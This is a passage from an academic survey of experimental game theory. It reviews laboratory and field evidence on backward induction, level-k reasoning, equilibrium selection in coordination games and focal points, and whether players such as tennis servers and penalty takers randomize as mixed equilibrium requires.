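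In another of their games, players had little motive for revenge, because the risky choice benefited both of them if the second player responded sensibly. When a bad response cost the second player a lot, most first players took the risk, and every second player they relied on responded sensibly. When it cost the second player only 2 cents, most first players played safe. Goeree and Holt then multiplied the payoffs by five but kept the cost of a bad response at 2 cents. The first player played safe in 80 percent of pairs, and only 16 percent of pairs reached the subgame perfect outcome. The first player stood to lose five times as much from a bad response, which the second player had no more reason to avoid than before.

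The centipede game requires more steps of reasoning. Two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let the pot grow. Suppose the first player can take 40 cents and leave the other 10, or pass. Each pass doubles both amounts and gives the other player the same choice, so the second player can take 80 and leave 20, then the first can take 160 and leave 40, and finally the second can take 320 and leave 80. If the second player passes that last time, the first gets 640 and the second 160. By backward induction, selfish players end the game at once, with 40 cents for the first and 10 for the second.

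Laboratory subjects rarely stop at the first move, and they don't have to be confused to pass. If the first player passes and the second takes, the first gets 20 cents instead of 40. If the second also passes, the first can take 160 cents. Passing is therefore better if the chance that the second player passes is above one in seven. The first player should stop at the first move only if they are nearly sure that the second will reason back to the start.

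Chess players are used to thinking ahead, so they seemed a good test of whether stopping early in the centipede game depends on skill. *Field Centipedes* (2009), by Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij, reported that 69 percent of the chess players in a field experiment stopped at the first move, as did every grandmaster. Students also came closer to the equilibrium when they played against chess players. Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff got the opposite result in 2011, when their chess players almost never stopped at the first move. Many of the same players did well at a game in which two people take turns adding a small number to a running total, and the first to reach 100 wins. A player in a winning position in that game can win whatever the other does, so it tests backward reasoning without requiring any trust in the opponent's reasoning. The conflict between the two studies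 remains unresolved, but the 2011 result is hard to explain by an inability to reason backward. The students' response to chess-playing opponents also suggests that expectations about the other player matter a great deal.

### Which payoffs people look at

Choices are only indirect evidence of how players reason. Colin Camerer, Eric Johnson and their collaborators collected more direct evidence in the 1990s with a bargaining game in which two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that changes from one period to the next. The computer hid the sums for the three periods, let players uncover them one at a time as often as they liked, and recorded the order. To find the equilibrium, a player should look at the last sum first, because the value of waiting determines what the other player will accept now. The experimenters taught one group to reason backward, without telling them how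 to search, and that group looked at the sums in backward order and solved the games. Untrained players usually didn't search in that order, and their offers departed from the equilibrium. Those whose searches came closer to that order made or accepted offers closer to the equilibrium.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues applied the same method to payoff tables. A player who treats the other's choice as random needs only their own payoffs, but a player who wants to predict the other must also look at the other's payoffs. Players' searches generally fit the way of thinking their choices had suggested. Players who departed from the search pattern that equilibrium requires also tended to depart from equilibrium choices, so combining the two kinds of data gave better predictions than choices alone. This is good evidence that many players never do the equilibrium calculation, rather than doing it and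 getting it wrong. It doesn't show why, since someone who expects the opponent to ignore strategy has little reason to look at the opponent's payoffs.

### Choosing level 0

Every prediction of a level-k model depends on what the modeller assumes level 0 does. Modellers usually assume that level 0 chooses at random, but Crawford and colleagues describe exceptions. When some options have labels that stand out, level 0 favors those. When players can send messages before a game, level 0 tells the truth and believes what it hears. A critic could fairly object that this freedom lets a modeller explain almost anything. Crawford and colleagues reply that all these versions rest on one principle, that people begin from a naive first impression of what others will do. They accept that more work is needed to see how well the same estimates carry over to different kinds of games.

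Another answer is to measure level 0. Wang and colleagues used a method from Burchardi and Penczynski, who put players in teams of two. Each player suggested a choice and sent one message to persuade the teammate, before seeing what the teammate had written. The message was a player's only way to influence the teammate, so players had a reason to explain their thinking. Research assistants read the messages and recorded how many steps of reasoning each player had taken and where the reasoning had started.

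In the guessing game, 35 of the 72 students revealed what they thought an unthinking (level-0) player would do. Their average was 57.6, somewhat above the usual assumption of 50. Using 57.6 instead would raise a level-1 guess from 33.3 to 38.4. The messages of 11 students showed no strategic thinking, and these students suggested 49.8 on average, which isn't reliably different from what the others expected. The usual assumption is therefore fairly close in this game. The 11 students also matter because many modellers treat level 0 as something that only level-1 players imagine.

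A variant of the 11–20 game gave different results. In the original, two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, plus a bonus of 20 if they ask for exactly one less than the other player. An obvious naive choice is 20, so level 1 asks for 19, level 2 for 18 and level 3 for 17, and most people choose one of these. Jacob Goeree, Philippe Louis and Jingjing Zhang arranged the amounts in a row of boxes, running from 19 down to 11, with 20 at the right-hand end. The bonus now went to whoever chose the box immediately to the left of the other player's. Level 1 should then choose 11, and only a level-9 player would choose 19, but people mostly chose 19 or 20.

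Wang and colleagues got the same result and used the messages to find out why. Of the 31 students they placed at level 0, only 12 suggested 20, and 8 suggested 19. If level 0 behaves this way, 19 is the best response to it and 20 is the best response to 19, so the popular choices belong to levels 1 and 2. The more strategic players overestimated how often level 0 would choose 20, giving it a probability of 70 percent on average. But 34 of the 47 students who chose 19 or 20 mentioned wanting a secure payoff, so many of them may have taken a large sure amount without trying to outguess anyone. Measuring level 0 makes the model fit here, though it would have to be measured again for each new game.

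Explaining some patterns may require a different kind of player. In *Heuristic Centred-Belief Players*, Wolff (2025) studied a game in which two players each ask for 27, 30 or 33 euros and get it unless they both ask for the same amount. A level-1 player asks for 33, a level-2 player for 30 and a level-3 player for 33 again. Players chose the middle amount least often, which none of the usual behavioral models predicts. Wolff's analysis of stated beliefs suggests that a group of players avoid the middle amount because they think others are most likely to choose it.

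### Whether people have a fixed level

If a level measured how well somebody reasons, the same person should have roughly the same level in every game. Several experiments have found little such stability. Part of the instability may come from the method, because an experimenter who is wrong about level 0 will also assign the wrong level to the players above it. In the study by Wang and colleagues, students' choices in the guessing game and the rearranged 11–20 game were essentially uncorrelated (−0.02). The levels that research assistants inferred from messages had a correlation of about 0.26 or 0.27, depending on how generously they read the messages. Both of these correlations are positive but weak, and neither reached the usual standard of statistical significance.

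People may also adjust to their opponents. A 2025 experiment by Wei James Chen, Meng-Jhang Fong and Po-Hsuan Lin found that subjects' levels of reasoning were more stable across games when they played against robots whose level they knew. Against humans, a player's level depends on a guess about the opponent as well as the player's own ability, and the guess can change from game to game.

Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, used stated beliefs to distinguish levels of reasoning that can lead to the same choice. Their 394 students played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner and a three in four chance of continuing after every round. At the start of each game, a student chose one of ten plans for the whole game, such as always defecting or copying the partner's last move. In the first and last games, students also estimated how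 many others would choose each plan. Two students might both always defect, one because she thinks others choose their plans at random (level 1) and the other because she expects them to defect (level 2).

Gill and Rosokha counted a student as belonging to a level if both the beliefs and the plan came close enough to what that level requires. They set the margin of error, about 11 percent of the attainable payoff, so as to place as many students as possible in exactly one level:

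| | Level 1 only | Level 2 only | Either level | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First game** | 14.7% | 20.1% | 34.5% | 30.7% |
| **Last game** | 7.6% | 32.7% | 25.6% | 34.1% |

Students with higher scores on a test of abstract reasoning were more likely to be at level 2 than at level 1, so a student's level partly reflects ability. But the share at level 2 also rose by more than half with experience, although ability probably changed little within a single session. About a third of the students fitted neither level, even with a margin chosen to suit the model, and another quarter to a third fitted both equally well.

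## Which equilibrium do players reach when there are several?

When two drivers meet head-on on a narrow road, they pass safely if both keep left or if both keep right. Each of these is an equilibrium, because a driver who alone changed sides would crash. A driver should keep left if they expect the other to keep left, and right otherwise, but the payoffs give no reason to expect either. Nash equilibrium therefore gives no single prediction when a game has several equilibria. The drivers may also fail to reach any equilibrium, since each may aim at a different one.

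Stricter definitions such as subgame perfect equilibrium don't help, because neither driver is making an empty threat and each would lose by deviating. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, uses the term strategic uncertainty for doubt about what others will do even when everyone knows the rules and payoffs.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

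The stag hunt makes the problem harder, because one equilibrium is better for everybody and the other is safer. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, used this version among others:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 90, 90 | 30, 45 |
| **Hare** | 45, 30 | 60, 60 |

One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it pays every player more, so here stag is payoff-dominant, at 90 against 60 for hare.

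Let p be the probability that the other player hunts hare. Stag is then worth 90 − 60p and hare 45 + 15p, so stag is the better choice when p is below 0.6. Game theorists call this 60 percent the size of stag's basin of attraction. In a game like this, an action is risk-dominant if its basin is larger than one half, or equivalently if it is the best response to a player who is equally likely to choose either action, so stag is risk-dominant here. If a lone hare hunter gets 65 instead of 45, and a lone stag hunter gets 20 instead of 30, stag is worth 90 − 70p, hare is worth 65 − 5p, and stag's basin shrinks to 38 percent. Stag is still payoff-dominant, but hare is now risk-dominant.

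In 1988 Harsanyi and Selten published a general theory of equilibrium selection that uses both ideas. They assumed that players reason their way to a shared expectation before the game starts. They gave payoff dominance priority and used risk dominance to settle the cases that payoff dominance leaves open, so their theory predicts stag in both versions.

The global-games argument supports risk dominance instead. It assumes players are slightly unsure of the payoffs. Suppose hunting hare is worth x whatever the other hunter does, hunting stag is worth 90 if both hunters do it and 30 if only one does, and each hunter estimates x with a small, separate error.

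1. A hunter whose estimate is above 90 hunts hare, since stag can't pay more than that.
2. A hunter whose estimate is just below 90 sees about an even chance that the other's estimate is above 90. Stag is then worth at most about 60, halfway between 90 and 30, so this hunter chooses hare too.
3. The same reasoning now applies to a hunter with a slightly lower estimate, and it continues down to 60.
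4. Below 30 stag is always better, and the same steps run upward from there, also to 60.

The only outcome left is that players choose stag when x is below 60 and hare when it is above. At exactly 60, stag and hare are equally good against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either, so the argument selects the risk-dominant equilibrium.

Economists have used this argument widely, for example to model bank runs, but it needs a long chain of reasoning like the one few people completed in the guessing game. Crawford and colleagues think limited reasoning is a better basis for the same prediction. A level-1 player expects the other player to choose at random and so takes the risk-dominant action, and players at every higher level then do the same. They add that in more complicated games the two arguments can lead to different equilibria.

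### Stag hunts in the laboratory

Dal Bó and colleagues pooled the data from eight earlier experiments, with 970 subjects, and then ran their own. Students at Brown University played 16 stag hunts at a time for 15 rounds, with a new partner in each round. Stag always paid 90 to a pair and hare 60, and only the payoffs for failing to match varied. Six of the games show the pattern:

| Lone hare hunter gets | Lone stag hunter gets | Basin of stag | Chose stag, round 1 | Chose stag, round 15 |
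|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 76% | 84% | 97% |
| 45 | 30 | 60% | 74% | 80% |
| 45 | 20 | 53% | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 20 | 38% | 47% | 20% |
| 85 | 40 | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 10 | 9% | 40% | 9% |

Payoff dominance predicts play badly because it selects stag in every row. Risk dominance does better, but more people chose stag in the fifth row, where it is not risk-dominant, than in the third, where it is. The size of stag's basin is a better guide, because the share choosing stag generally rose with it, and more steeply as players gained experience. Play could still differ widely between sessions of the same game. In one game where stag's basin was 57 percent, more than 90 percent of players in one session came to choose stag, but fewer than 20 percent did in another.

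The setting also mattered. Students who played only one stag hunt per round chose stag more often than those who played 16, and their rate of choosing stag reached high levels even in the game from the fourth row, where hare is risk-dominant. Attitudes to risk don't seem to explain the variation, because behavior hardly changed when the experimenters paid in chances of winning a fixed prize, a method meant to make people neutral toward risk. Some of the variation may come from differences between people. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025) found in *Coordination and Cooperation* that people who choose stag are also more likely to cooperate in repeated games with no fixed end.

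### When one person can spoil the result

The high-payoff equilibrium is much more fragile in a stag hunt with many hunters. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, put students at Texas A&M University into groups of 14 to 16. Each student chose an effort from 1 to 7 and received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own. Each earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 earned only 10 cents if anyone else chose 1. Every common effort is an equilibrium, because a student who alone goes one step higher loses 10 cents, and one who alone goes one step lower saves 10 cents on effort but loses 20 by lowering the group's minimum.

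Subjects' first choices varied widely. The experimenters announced the lowest effort after each round, and by the tenth round 72 percent of subjects were choosing 1, the most common choice in every session. Crawford argues that there is good reason to think they understood the game, because when the experimenters made effort free, 84 percent chose 7 at once and 96 percent did by the fifth round. When the cost came back, 84 percent chose 1 within five rounds.

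The same payoffs gave different results in pairs. Among pairs who stayed together, 90 percent of subjects reached 7 within seven rounds. Where partners changed every round, effort showed no clear trend. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is the same for any number of players, but choosing it is riskier in larger groups. Choosing 7 is at least as good on average as choosing 1 only if the chance that nobody else chooses 1 is at least one half. If players independently choose either 7 or 1, a player in a pair needs to be 50 percent sure that the other will choose 7, while a player in a group of 15 needs to be 95 percent sure of each of the other 14. Pairs who stayed together had a further advantage, since one player could raise their effort now in the hope that the other would follow.

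Goeree and Holt had two players each choose an effort from 110 to 170. Each player earned the lower of the two efforts minus a cost of c for each unit of their own effort. For any c between 0 and 1, every common effort is an equilibrium, and 170 is the best one for both players. When only c was changed, most of the 50 subjects chose close to 170 with c at 0.1 and close to 110 with c at 0.9.

The change makes sense if a player is unsure what the other will choose. Suppose the other is equally likely to choose 110 or 170. When effort is cheap, choosing 170 earns 123 on average and choosing 110 earns 99. When effort is expensive, choosing 170 loses 13 on average and choosing 110 earns 11. Even then, each player would earn more if both chose 170 than if both chose 110, but only by 6.

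### Payoffs outside the equilibria

Payoffs that no equilibrium ever reaches can also decide whether players coordinate. In another of Goeree and Holt's games, Row chose Low or High and Column could also choose Safe:

| | Low | High | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 90, 90 | 0, 0 | x, 40 |
| **High** | 0, 0 | 180, 180 | 0, 40 |

Column should never choose Safe, because picking Low or High at random earns at least 45 on average whatever Row does, which is more than Safe pays. Since x matters only when Column chooses Safe, its value has no effect on the equilibria. Yet when x was 0, 80 percent of pairs both chose High, and when it was 400, only 32 percent did. Another 16 percent both chose Low, and the rest failed to coordinate. A row player may choose Low in the hope of getting the 400, and a column player who suspects this has a reason to choose Low as well.

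Players may even prefer an action that belongs to no equilibrium. Goeree and Holt tried a game devised by the economist David Kreps, in which one of Column's four actions paid 30 cents whatever Row did and was the only one not played in any equilibrium. With each of the other three, Column could earn at most 20 cents more but could also lose $1 or more. Seventeen of the 25 column players took the 30 cents. This was the best response to the row players' actual choices, and each of the other actions would have lost money on average. Adding $3 to every payoff, so that nobody could lose money, barely changed the column players' choices.

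### Focal points

Players can also coordinate by using information the payoff table leaves out. Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people look for a focal point, a choice that stands out and that each expects the other to notice. He thought formal reasoning could not identify this choice, any more than it could prove "that a particular joke is bound to be funny."

Schelling's evidence came from hypothetical questions, such as asking two people to name the same side of a coin or the same meeting place in New York. Crawford's *Theory and experiment in the analysis of strategic interaction* reports that Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden repeated the exercise with controls. When they asked 88 subjects to write down any day of the year, they got 75 different answers. In a second group, where subjects were trying to match a partner, 44 percent wrote December 25, 19 percent wrote the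 day of the experiment and 9 percent wrote January 1. Two people drawn at random from the second group would match about a quarter of the time, far more often than two people from the first.

Dates give both players the same payoff, but focal points work much less well when the players' payoffs differ. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that players often coordinated on labels that stood out when payoffs were equal, but that these labels lost much of their effect when payoffs differed even slightly. A level-k model can explain why such a small difference matters. Suppose that matching on a famous landmark pays Ann $101 and Bob $100, while matching on an obscure one pays Ann $100 and Bob $101. Unthinking players lean toward whatever pays them more, and level-1 players assume the other player is unthinking. A level-1 Ann therefore expects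 Bob at the obscure landmark and goes there, while a level-1 Bob expects Ann at the famous one and goes there, so they fail to meet.

Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that raising the stakes made players choose the prominent label more often when payoffs were equal, but had no effect on coordination when payoffs were unequal.

Even with equal payoffs, people can overlook a good focal point. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, paid students $5 for choosing the same item as a partner. When the items were two little-known American presidents, James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64 percent chose Tianjin, the odd one out. When Abraham Lincoln and George Washington replaced the two presidents, only 22 percent chose Tianjin, and the rest divided almost evenly between the two men. Students could still see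 which item was different, since 80 percent picked Tianjin when the task was to agree on the odd one out. With famous names, they seem to have guessed which president others would favor instead of asking which rule would serve both players if both followed it.

Shared ideas of fairness can serve as focal points in bargaining. Crawford describes experiments by Alvin Roth and colleagues in which two people divided 100 lottery tickets, each worth a 1 percent chance of the holder's own prize. One prize was typically $20 and the other $5. If the two failed to agree, neither got anything, so almost any division could be an equilibrium. When neither knew the other's prize, nearly all pairs split the tickets equally. When both knew, agreements averaged about halfway between an equal split and the 20–80 split that equalizes expected winnings. But when players knew the other's prize only in chips,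 and not what the chips were worth in money, agreements stayed near an equal split. In standard theory, knowing the other's prize in chips is equivalent to knowing it in money, so the difference must come from what money means to people outside the laboratory.

### How the first round shapes the outcome

If people play repeatedly, their own history can become the focal point. In 1991 van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had groups of nine play a version of the game in which pay depended on the group's median effort instead of its lowest. Each player earned more when the median was higher and lost money for being far from it. One careless player could no longer ruin the result, and with few exceptions each group settled within five or ten rounds on the median of its own first round. That median varied between groups and was usually below the maximum of 7, so most groups ended up in an equilibrium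 that was worse for every member than a higher one. In the large groups whose pay depended on the lowest effort, play fell toward the bottom wherever it had started.

Changing players' expectations before play can move a group to a better equilibrium. In a later experiment, 18 people bid in each round for nine places in the median game. The price quickly rose so high that players could earn it back only at the best equilibrium, which they then reached. The auction had given the places to the most optimistic bidders, and everyone who paid could see that the others had paid too.

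A group's history seems to affect its play more than it does, because a group that starts badly may consist of cautious players who would have done badly anyway. *How large looms the ghost of the past?* tested this with stag hunts in which the experimenter assigned precedents at random. Precedent still mattered, but less than the naturally occurring differences between groups had suggested, and attitudes to risk explained some of the gap.

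### What remains of the prediction

Selection theories don't remove the need to observe play. Crawford checked Harsanyi and Selten's theory against five versions of van Huyck and colleagues' games. Depending on the version, the theory correctly predicted 15 to 52 percent of first choices and 0 to 67 percent of final ones. Using risk dominance instead did no better overall. Yet in four of the five versions, play converged quickly to an equilibrium.

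It is fairly safe to predict that people who play repeatedly and see the results will reach *some* equilibrium. The prediction is not safe for people who meet only once, as shown by the pairs who failed to coordinate in Goeree and Holt's games. Predicting which equilibrium players will reach takes more information than the list of equilibria. The best one is unlikely when the group is large, when one person can waste the others' expensive effort, or when its basin of attraction is small. An obvious label helps mainly when nobody prefers a different equilibrium. When a group's result depends on its typical member, the first round predicts the outcome better than any of the theories.

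## Do players randomize as equilibrium requires?

In rock-paper-scissors the players don't have to choose among several equilibria, because there is only one. They have a different difficulty, which is to be unpredictable in exactly the right proportions. Most tests of whether people can do this use two-person zero-sum games and have the same pair play many rounds. In equilibrium the players treat every round as a fresh start, which gives an experimenter three things to check:

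1. Each player uses each action at its equilibrium frequency.
2. All the actions a player uses succeed equally often.
3. A player's choices don't depend on what happened in earlier rounds.

A player can choose each action with its equilibrium frequency and still be predictable. In matching pennies, someone who strictly alternates between heads and tails plays each half the time, but loses every round once the opponent notices the pattern.

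### Why anyone would mix in the right proportions

In the audit game, neither player has a positive reason to keep to the equilibrium mix. In a long contest with one observant opponent, a player does have a reason, because the opponent will exploit any departure from the mix. But players who are sure that the other side is randomizing correctly won't need to watch for departures, so if both are sure, neither has that reason to keep to the mix.

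Theorists call Harsanyi's answer, which relies on small random variations in payoffs, purification. Say that cheating gives each taxpayer an extra private payoff a, a thrill for some and a pang of guilt for others, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Auditing gives the inspector a similar private payoff b, depending perhaps on how tired the inspector is that day. If q is the probability of an audit, cheating is worth 10 − 40q + a, so the taxpayer cheats when a is above 40q − 10. If p is the probability of cheating, the inspector audits when b is above 2 − 10p. The chances of this happening are

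p = (11 − 40q)/2 and q = (10p − 1)/2,

and the only solution is about p = 0.15 and q = 0.27. If the private payoffs range only from −0.1 to 0.1, the solution is about p = 0.195 and q = 0.252. As the range shrinks to nothing, the probabilities approach the one fifth and one quarter of the mixed equilibrium. Yet at every step almost every taxpayer and inspector strictly prefers what they do.

Purification removes the need to toss a coin, but taxpayers must still expect the right audit rate, because their threshold for cheating depends on it. When the same two people play repeatedly, their private payoffs must also change unpredictably from round to round. A taxpayer who enjoys cheating on Monday probably enjoys it on Tuesday too, and an inspector who sees the same taxpayer every day could learn this. Purification is therefore most convincing for large populations whose members meet only once.

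### O'Neill's card game

Laboratory tests of equilibrium had almost stopped by the mid-1960s because they had given it so little support, the game theorist Barry O'Neill later recalled. The experimenters had to assume that players valued money in proportion to its amount, which weakened the tests. In 1987 O'Neill published an experiment that avoided this assumption by using a game with only two outcomes, winning or losing the same sum. A player who prefers winning has the same equilibrium strategy whatever their attitude to risk.

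Each player holds a joker and three number cards (an ace, a two and a three), and both show a card simultaneously. The first player wins if both show jokers or if they show different number cards, and the second player wins otherwise. Suppose the second player shows the joker with probability q and each number card with equal probability. The first player then wins with probability q by showing the joker and 2(1 − q)/3 by showing a number card, and these are equal at q = 2/5. By the same calculation, the second player's chances are equal when the first player shows the joker with probability 2/5. Each should therefore show the joker 40 percent of the time and each number card 20 percent, and the first player should win 40 percent of the rounds.

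O'Neill had 25 fixed pairs play 105 rounds each. The two sides showed the joker about 36 and 43 percent of the time, and the first players won close to 40 percent of the rounds. These results seemed to support the theory.

Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, reexamined the individual sequences of cards. (Minimax is the usual name for equilibrium play in zero-sum games.) They found strong serial correlation, meaning that a player's next card depended on earlier ones, and several players responded to their opponent's past cards. Brown and Rosenthal took this as evidence that the players didn't believe their opponents were playing minimax, since studying the past cards of someone who truly randomizes is pointless. Play did not come closer to minimax with experience. Averages can hide such departures from minimax. If one player shows the joker 60 percent of the time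 and another 20 percent, they average 40 percent, but both are easy to beat.

### Serves and penalty kicks

Perhaps 105 rounds for small change is too little practice. Professional athletes play games of this kind for years and for high stakes. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, treat a tennis serve as a game in which the server aims to the receiver's left or right while the receiver leans one way or the other. In their made-up example, the server's chances of winning the point are:

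| | Receiver leans left | Receiver leans right |
|---|---|---|
| **Serve left** | 58% | 79% |
| **Serve right** | 73% | 49% |

In equilibrium the receiver leans left two thirds of the time, and the server then wins 65 percent of points with either serve. A researcher watching a real match sees where the ball went and who won the point, but not the receiver's lean or the four probabilities, and so can't calculate how often the players should serve or lean left. The researcher can still test whether both serves win equally often, but this tests the receiver, because the receiver's mix makes the two serves equally good. The only evidence of how well the server randomizes is whether the order of the serves is predictable.

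Mark Walker and John Wooders ran the first such test in 2001, on about 3,000 serves from ten men's championship matches. Each match gave them four series, one for each server on each side of the court. They rejected equal success for the two serve directions at the 5 percent level in one of the 40 series, and chance alone would produce about two rejections. However, the servers switched direction more often than random play would produce. Hsu, Huang and Tang followed up in 2007 with 27 matches, including women's and junior ones, and found equal success and no excess switching.

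Penalty kicks in soccer are harder to study, because a kicker takes few of them and rarely meets the same goalkeeper twice, and the payoffs depend on who is playing. Pierre-André Chiappori, Levitt and Timothy Groseclose (2002) collected all 459 penalties from three years of the top French and Italian leagues and worked out which equilibrium predictions still apply when different players are pooled. The data matched those predictions. For instance, kickers chose the center more often than goalkeepers did. The evidence on individuals was less clear, since five of the 27 kickers who took at least five penalties had significantly different success rates across directions at the 10 percent level, against 2.7 expected by chance.

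Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, studied 1,417 penalties, focusing on 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who each took part in at least 30 over five years. Success rates to the left and right differed significantly for only two of the kickers, and the players' choices were independent over time. That is impressive, but thirty penalties in five years are usually weeks apart, so a kicker has little temptation to fall into a pattern. Gauriot and colleagues also object that Palacios-Huerta's test ignores that opponents change from kick to kick.

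### What the tests could have detected

A small sample can make a false theory look right. Suppose the receiver in the example leans left 60 percent of the time instead of 66.7. The server would then win 66.4 percent of points by serving left and 63.4 percent by serving right. With 30 serves, half of them each way, luck alone typically moves the two success rates about 17 points apart, which would hide a gap of three. Gauriot and colleagues calculated that the main test Walker and Wooders used, applied to 40 such series, would detect this receiver's mistake 5.5 percent of the time, when it would wrongly report a mistake 5 percent of the time even if the receiver made none. Their own stronger test would detect it 13 percent of the time. The early tennis results therefore could not distinguish good receivers from moderately bad ones.

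Gauriot and colleagues had far more data, 465,262 serves from 3,172 matches that the Hawk-Eye ball-tracking system recorded between 2005 and 2009. With 7,000 series, their test would have an 85 percent chance of detecting a receiver who leaned left 65 percent of the time, which is less than two percentage points from equilibrium. Men's play passed the test. For example, on first serves from the right-hand side of the court, male servers won 65.0 percent of points when they aimed left and 64.7 percent when they aimed right. Because the test includes a random draw to keep its false-alarm rate at exactly 5 percent, they ran it 10,000 times on the same data. It rejected equal success for men's first serves in one of those runs.

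This is the best evidence that people can mix as equilibrium requires, but the power calculation assumes that every receiver errs in the same direction. The test would be less likely to detect the errors if some receivers leaned too far left and others too far right.

Women's play fit the theory less well, and the test rejected equal success on their first serves in 45 percent of runs. When Gauriot and colleagues divided the matches by the receiver's ranking, the theory easily passed the test for the better half and clearly failed it for the rest. They suspect that selection is stricter in the men's game, where the serve is faster and a receiver who leans too often to one side may never reach the main courts. Even the women's departures from equilibrium were small. In the example, they correspond to leaning left about 65.3 percent of the time, and an opponent who exploited that perfectly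 would raise her chance of winning a match between equals from 50 to 51.4 percent. When Gauriot and colleagues applied the test to O'Neill's data, it rejected equal success in every run, even though the data contained only 5,250 choices.

Servers of both sexes were predictable because they switched direction too often. Among players who serve left and right equally often overall, a man who has just served right serves right again 42 percent of the time, and a woman 34 percent. Higher-ranked men were less predictable than lower-ranked men, but ranking made no difference among women. A receiver who knew about the habit could exploit it, and servers might get away with it only because receivers don't.

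Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, dispute both findings. They separate serves at the receiver's body from serves to either side, and they let the chance of success depend on the score and on the direction of the last two first serves. Both server and receiver may do better when a serve goes to the same spot as the one before, an effect they call muscle memory. If so, equilibrium allows some dependence between serves, but equal success must hold at every score and after every sequence of serves. They reject this condition for most elite players, including Federer, Nadal and Djokovic. Their results conflict less with those of Gauriot and colleagues than they seem to, because a serve that works too well in one situation and too badly in another can come out even over a whole match, and because sorting every serve into left or right mixes body serves in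 with the others.

Anderson and colleagues then computed the best serving strategy for each pairing, holding the receiver's play fixed. Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic would rise from 71 to 91.5 percent. The scoring system magnifies small advantages, since raising the chance of winning each point from 50 to 55 percent raises the chance of winning the game from 50 to 62 percent. Still, a gain of 20 percentage points for one of the best players in history is hard to believe as a forecast. Djokovic would adapt, and Anderson and colleagues advise against using these strategies. Less extreme strategies that still mix and are harder to detect also improved the servers' chances. Anderson and colleagues attribute servers' mistakes mainly to wrong beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths.

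The theory predicts play less well in other sports with plenty of data. Kovash and Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, examined more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 American football plays. Pitchers threw too many fastballs, football teams passed too seldom, and both switched between options too often. Expertise and high stakes evidently do not by themselves make players randomize as equilibrium requires.

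### Professionals in the laboratory

If tennis and soccer players randomize well in matches, they might have a general skill that students lack. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008), in *Experientia Docet*, had professional soccer players play O'Neill's game and a two-by-two game with the same structure as a penalty kick. The professionals came very close to equilibrium in their choice frequencies, success rates and independence over time, but college students did not. In O'Neill's game, the professionals used the four cards 39.8, 20.0, 19.8 and 20.4 percent of the time, and equilibrium requires 40, 20, 20 and 20.

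Levitt, List and Reiley (2009), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, could not reproduce the earlier finding that professionals randomize as equilibrium requires in laboratory games. They recruited students, bridge professionals, poker players at the 2006 World Series of Poker, and 32 players from three American soccer clubs. In a two-action game where equilibrium requires each side to play red 67 percent of the time, students played it 61 percent of the time and poker players 56 percent, and more than half of the individuals in each group departed significantly from the equilibrium mix. In O'Neill's game, the group averages were within a few percentage points of equilibrium, but roughly 20 to 45 percent of individuals departed significantly, depending on the group and role, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. The soccer professionals' averages were the furthest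 from equilibrium.

The poker players may have expected weak opponents and tried to exploit them. To test this, Levitt and colleagues had some of them play against a computer that started with equilibrium play and then exploited any pattern it detected. They told the players it would do this, but the players' choices came no closer to equilibrium. In the red-and-black game, players won 51 percent of rounds against a computer that chose at random with equal probabilities, when the best response would have won 75 percent. The players seem to have had trouble with the game itself. Levitt and colleagues cite separate evidence that online poker players do equalize the payoffs of their actions in poker.

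The two experiments differed in ways that might matter. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's players were Spanish and played 200 rounds in one role in a university laboratory. The American soccer players faced their own teammates in a locker room and played 75 rounds in each role. Soccer professionals are also often not penalty experts. Few ever take a penalty in a match, and when asked how they take them, 44 percent of the Americans described a fixed habit such as always kicking left. None of the 12 players who were asked whether the card game reminded them of another game mentioned penalty kicks.

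The Spanish data also fit the equilibrium too well. Over 200 rounds, a player who randomized would miss the equilibrium frequency by more than five points about one time in eight by chance. Levitt and colleagues report that none of the soccer players in the penalty game missed by that much. Wooders (2010), in *Does Experience Teach?*, reanalyzed the data and found that players who overused an action in the first half of the session tended to underuse it in the second. Their frequencies were also bunched much more tightly around the equilibrium than independent random choices would be. On these measures the students were closer to minimax than the professionals. People who keep a rough count of their choices and correct for imbalances would produce this pattern, though the data can't show that the players did so. Such people would come very close to the equilibrium frequencies, but an opponent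 who was also counting could predict their choices.

The evidence that people who randomize well in the field also do so in abstract games is weak. It comes from one group of players whose choices don't look random on closer inspection, and several other kinds of experts did no better than students.

### From experts in zero-sum games to other games

Tennis is close to an ideal setting for mixed equilibrium. The players clearly want to win, they get feedback on thousands of points, and coaches and opponents look for their habits. Unlike the audit game, tennis is zero-sum, so whatever a predictable player loses goes to the opponent, and the equilibrium mix is also the safest one. Tennis players also get far more practice than a taxpayer who files once a year.

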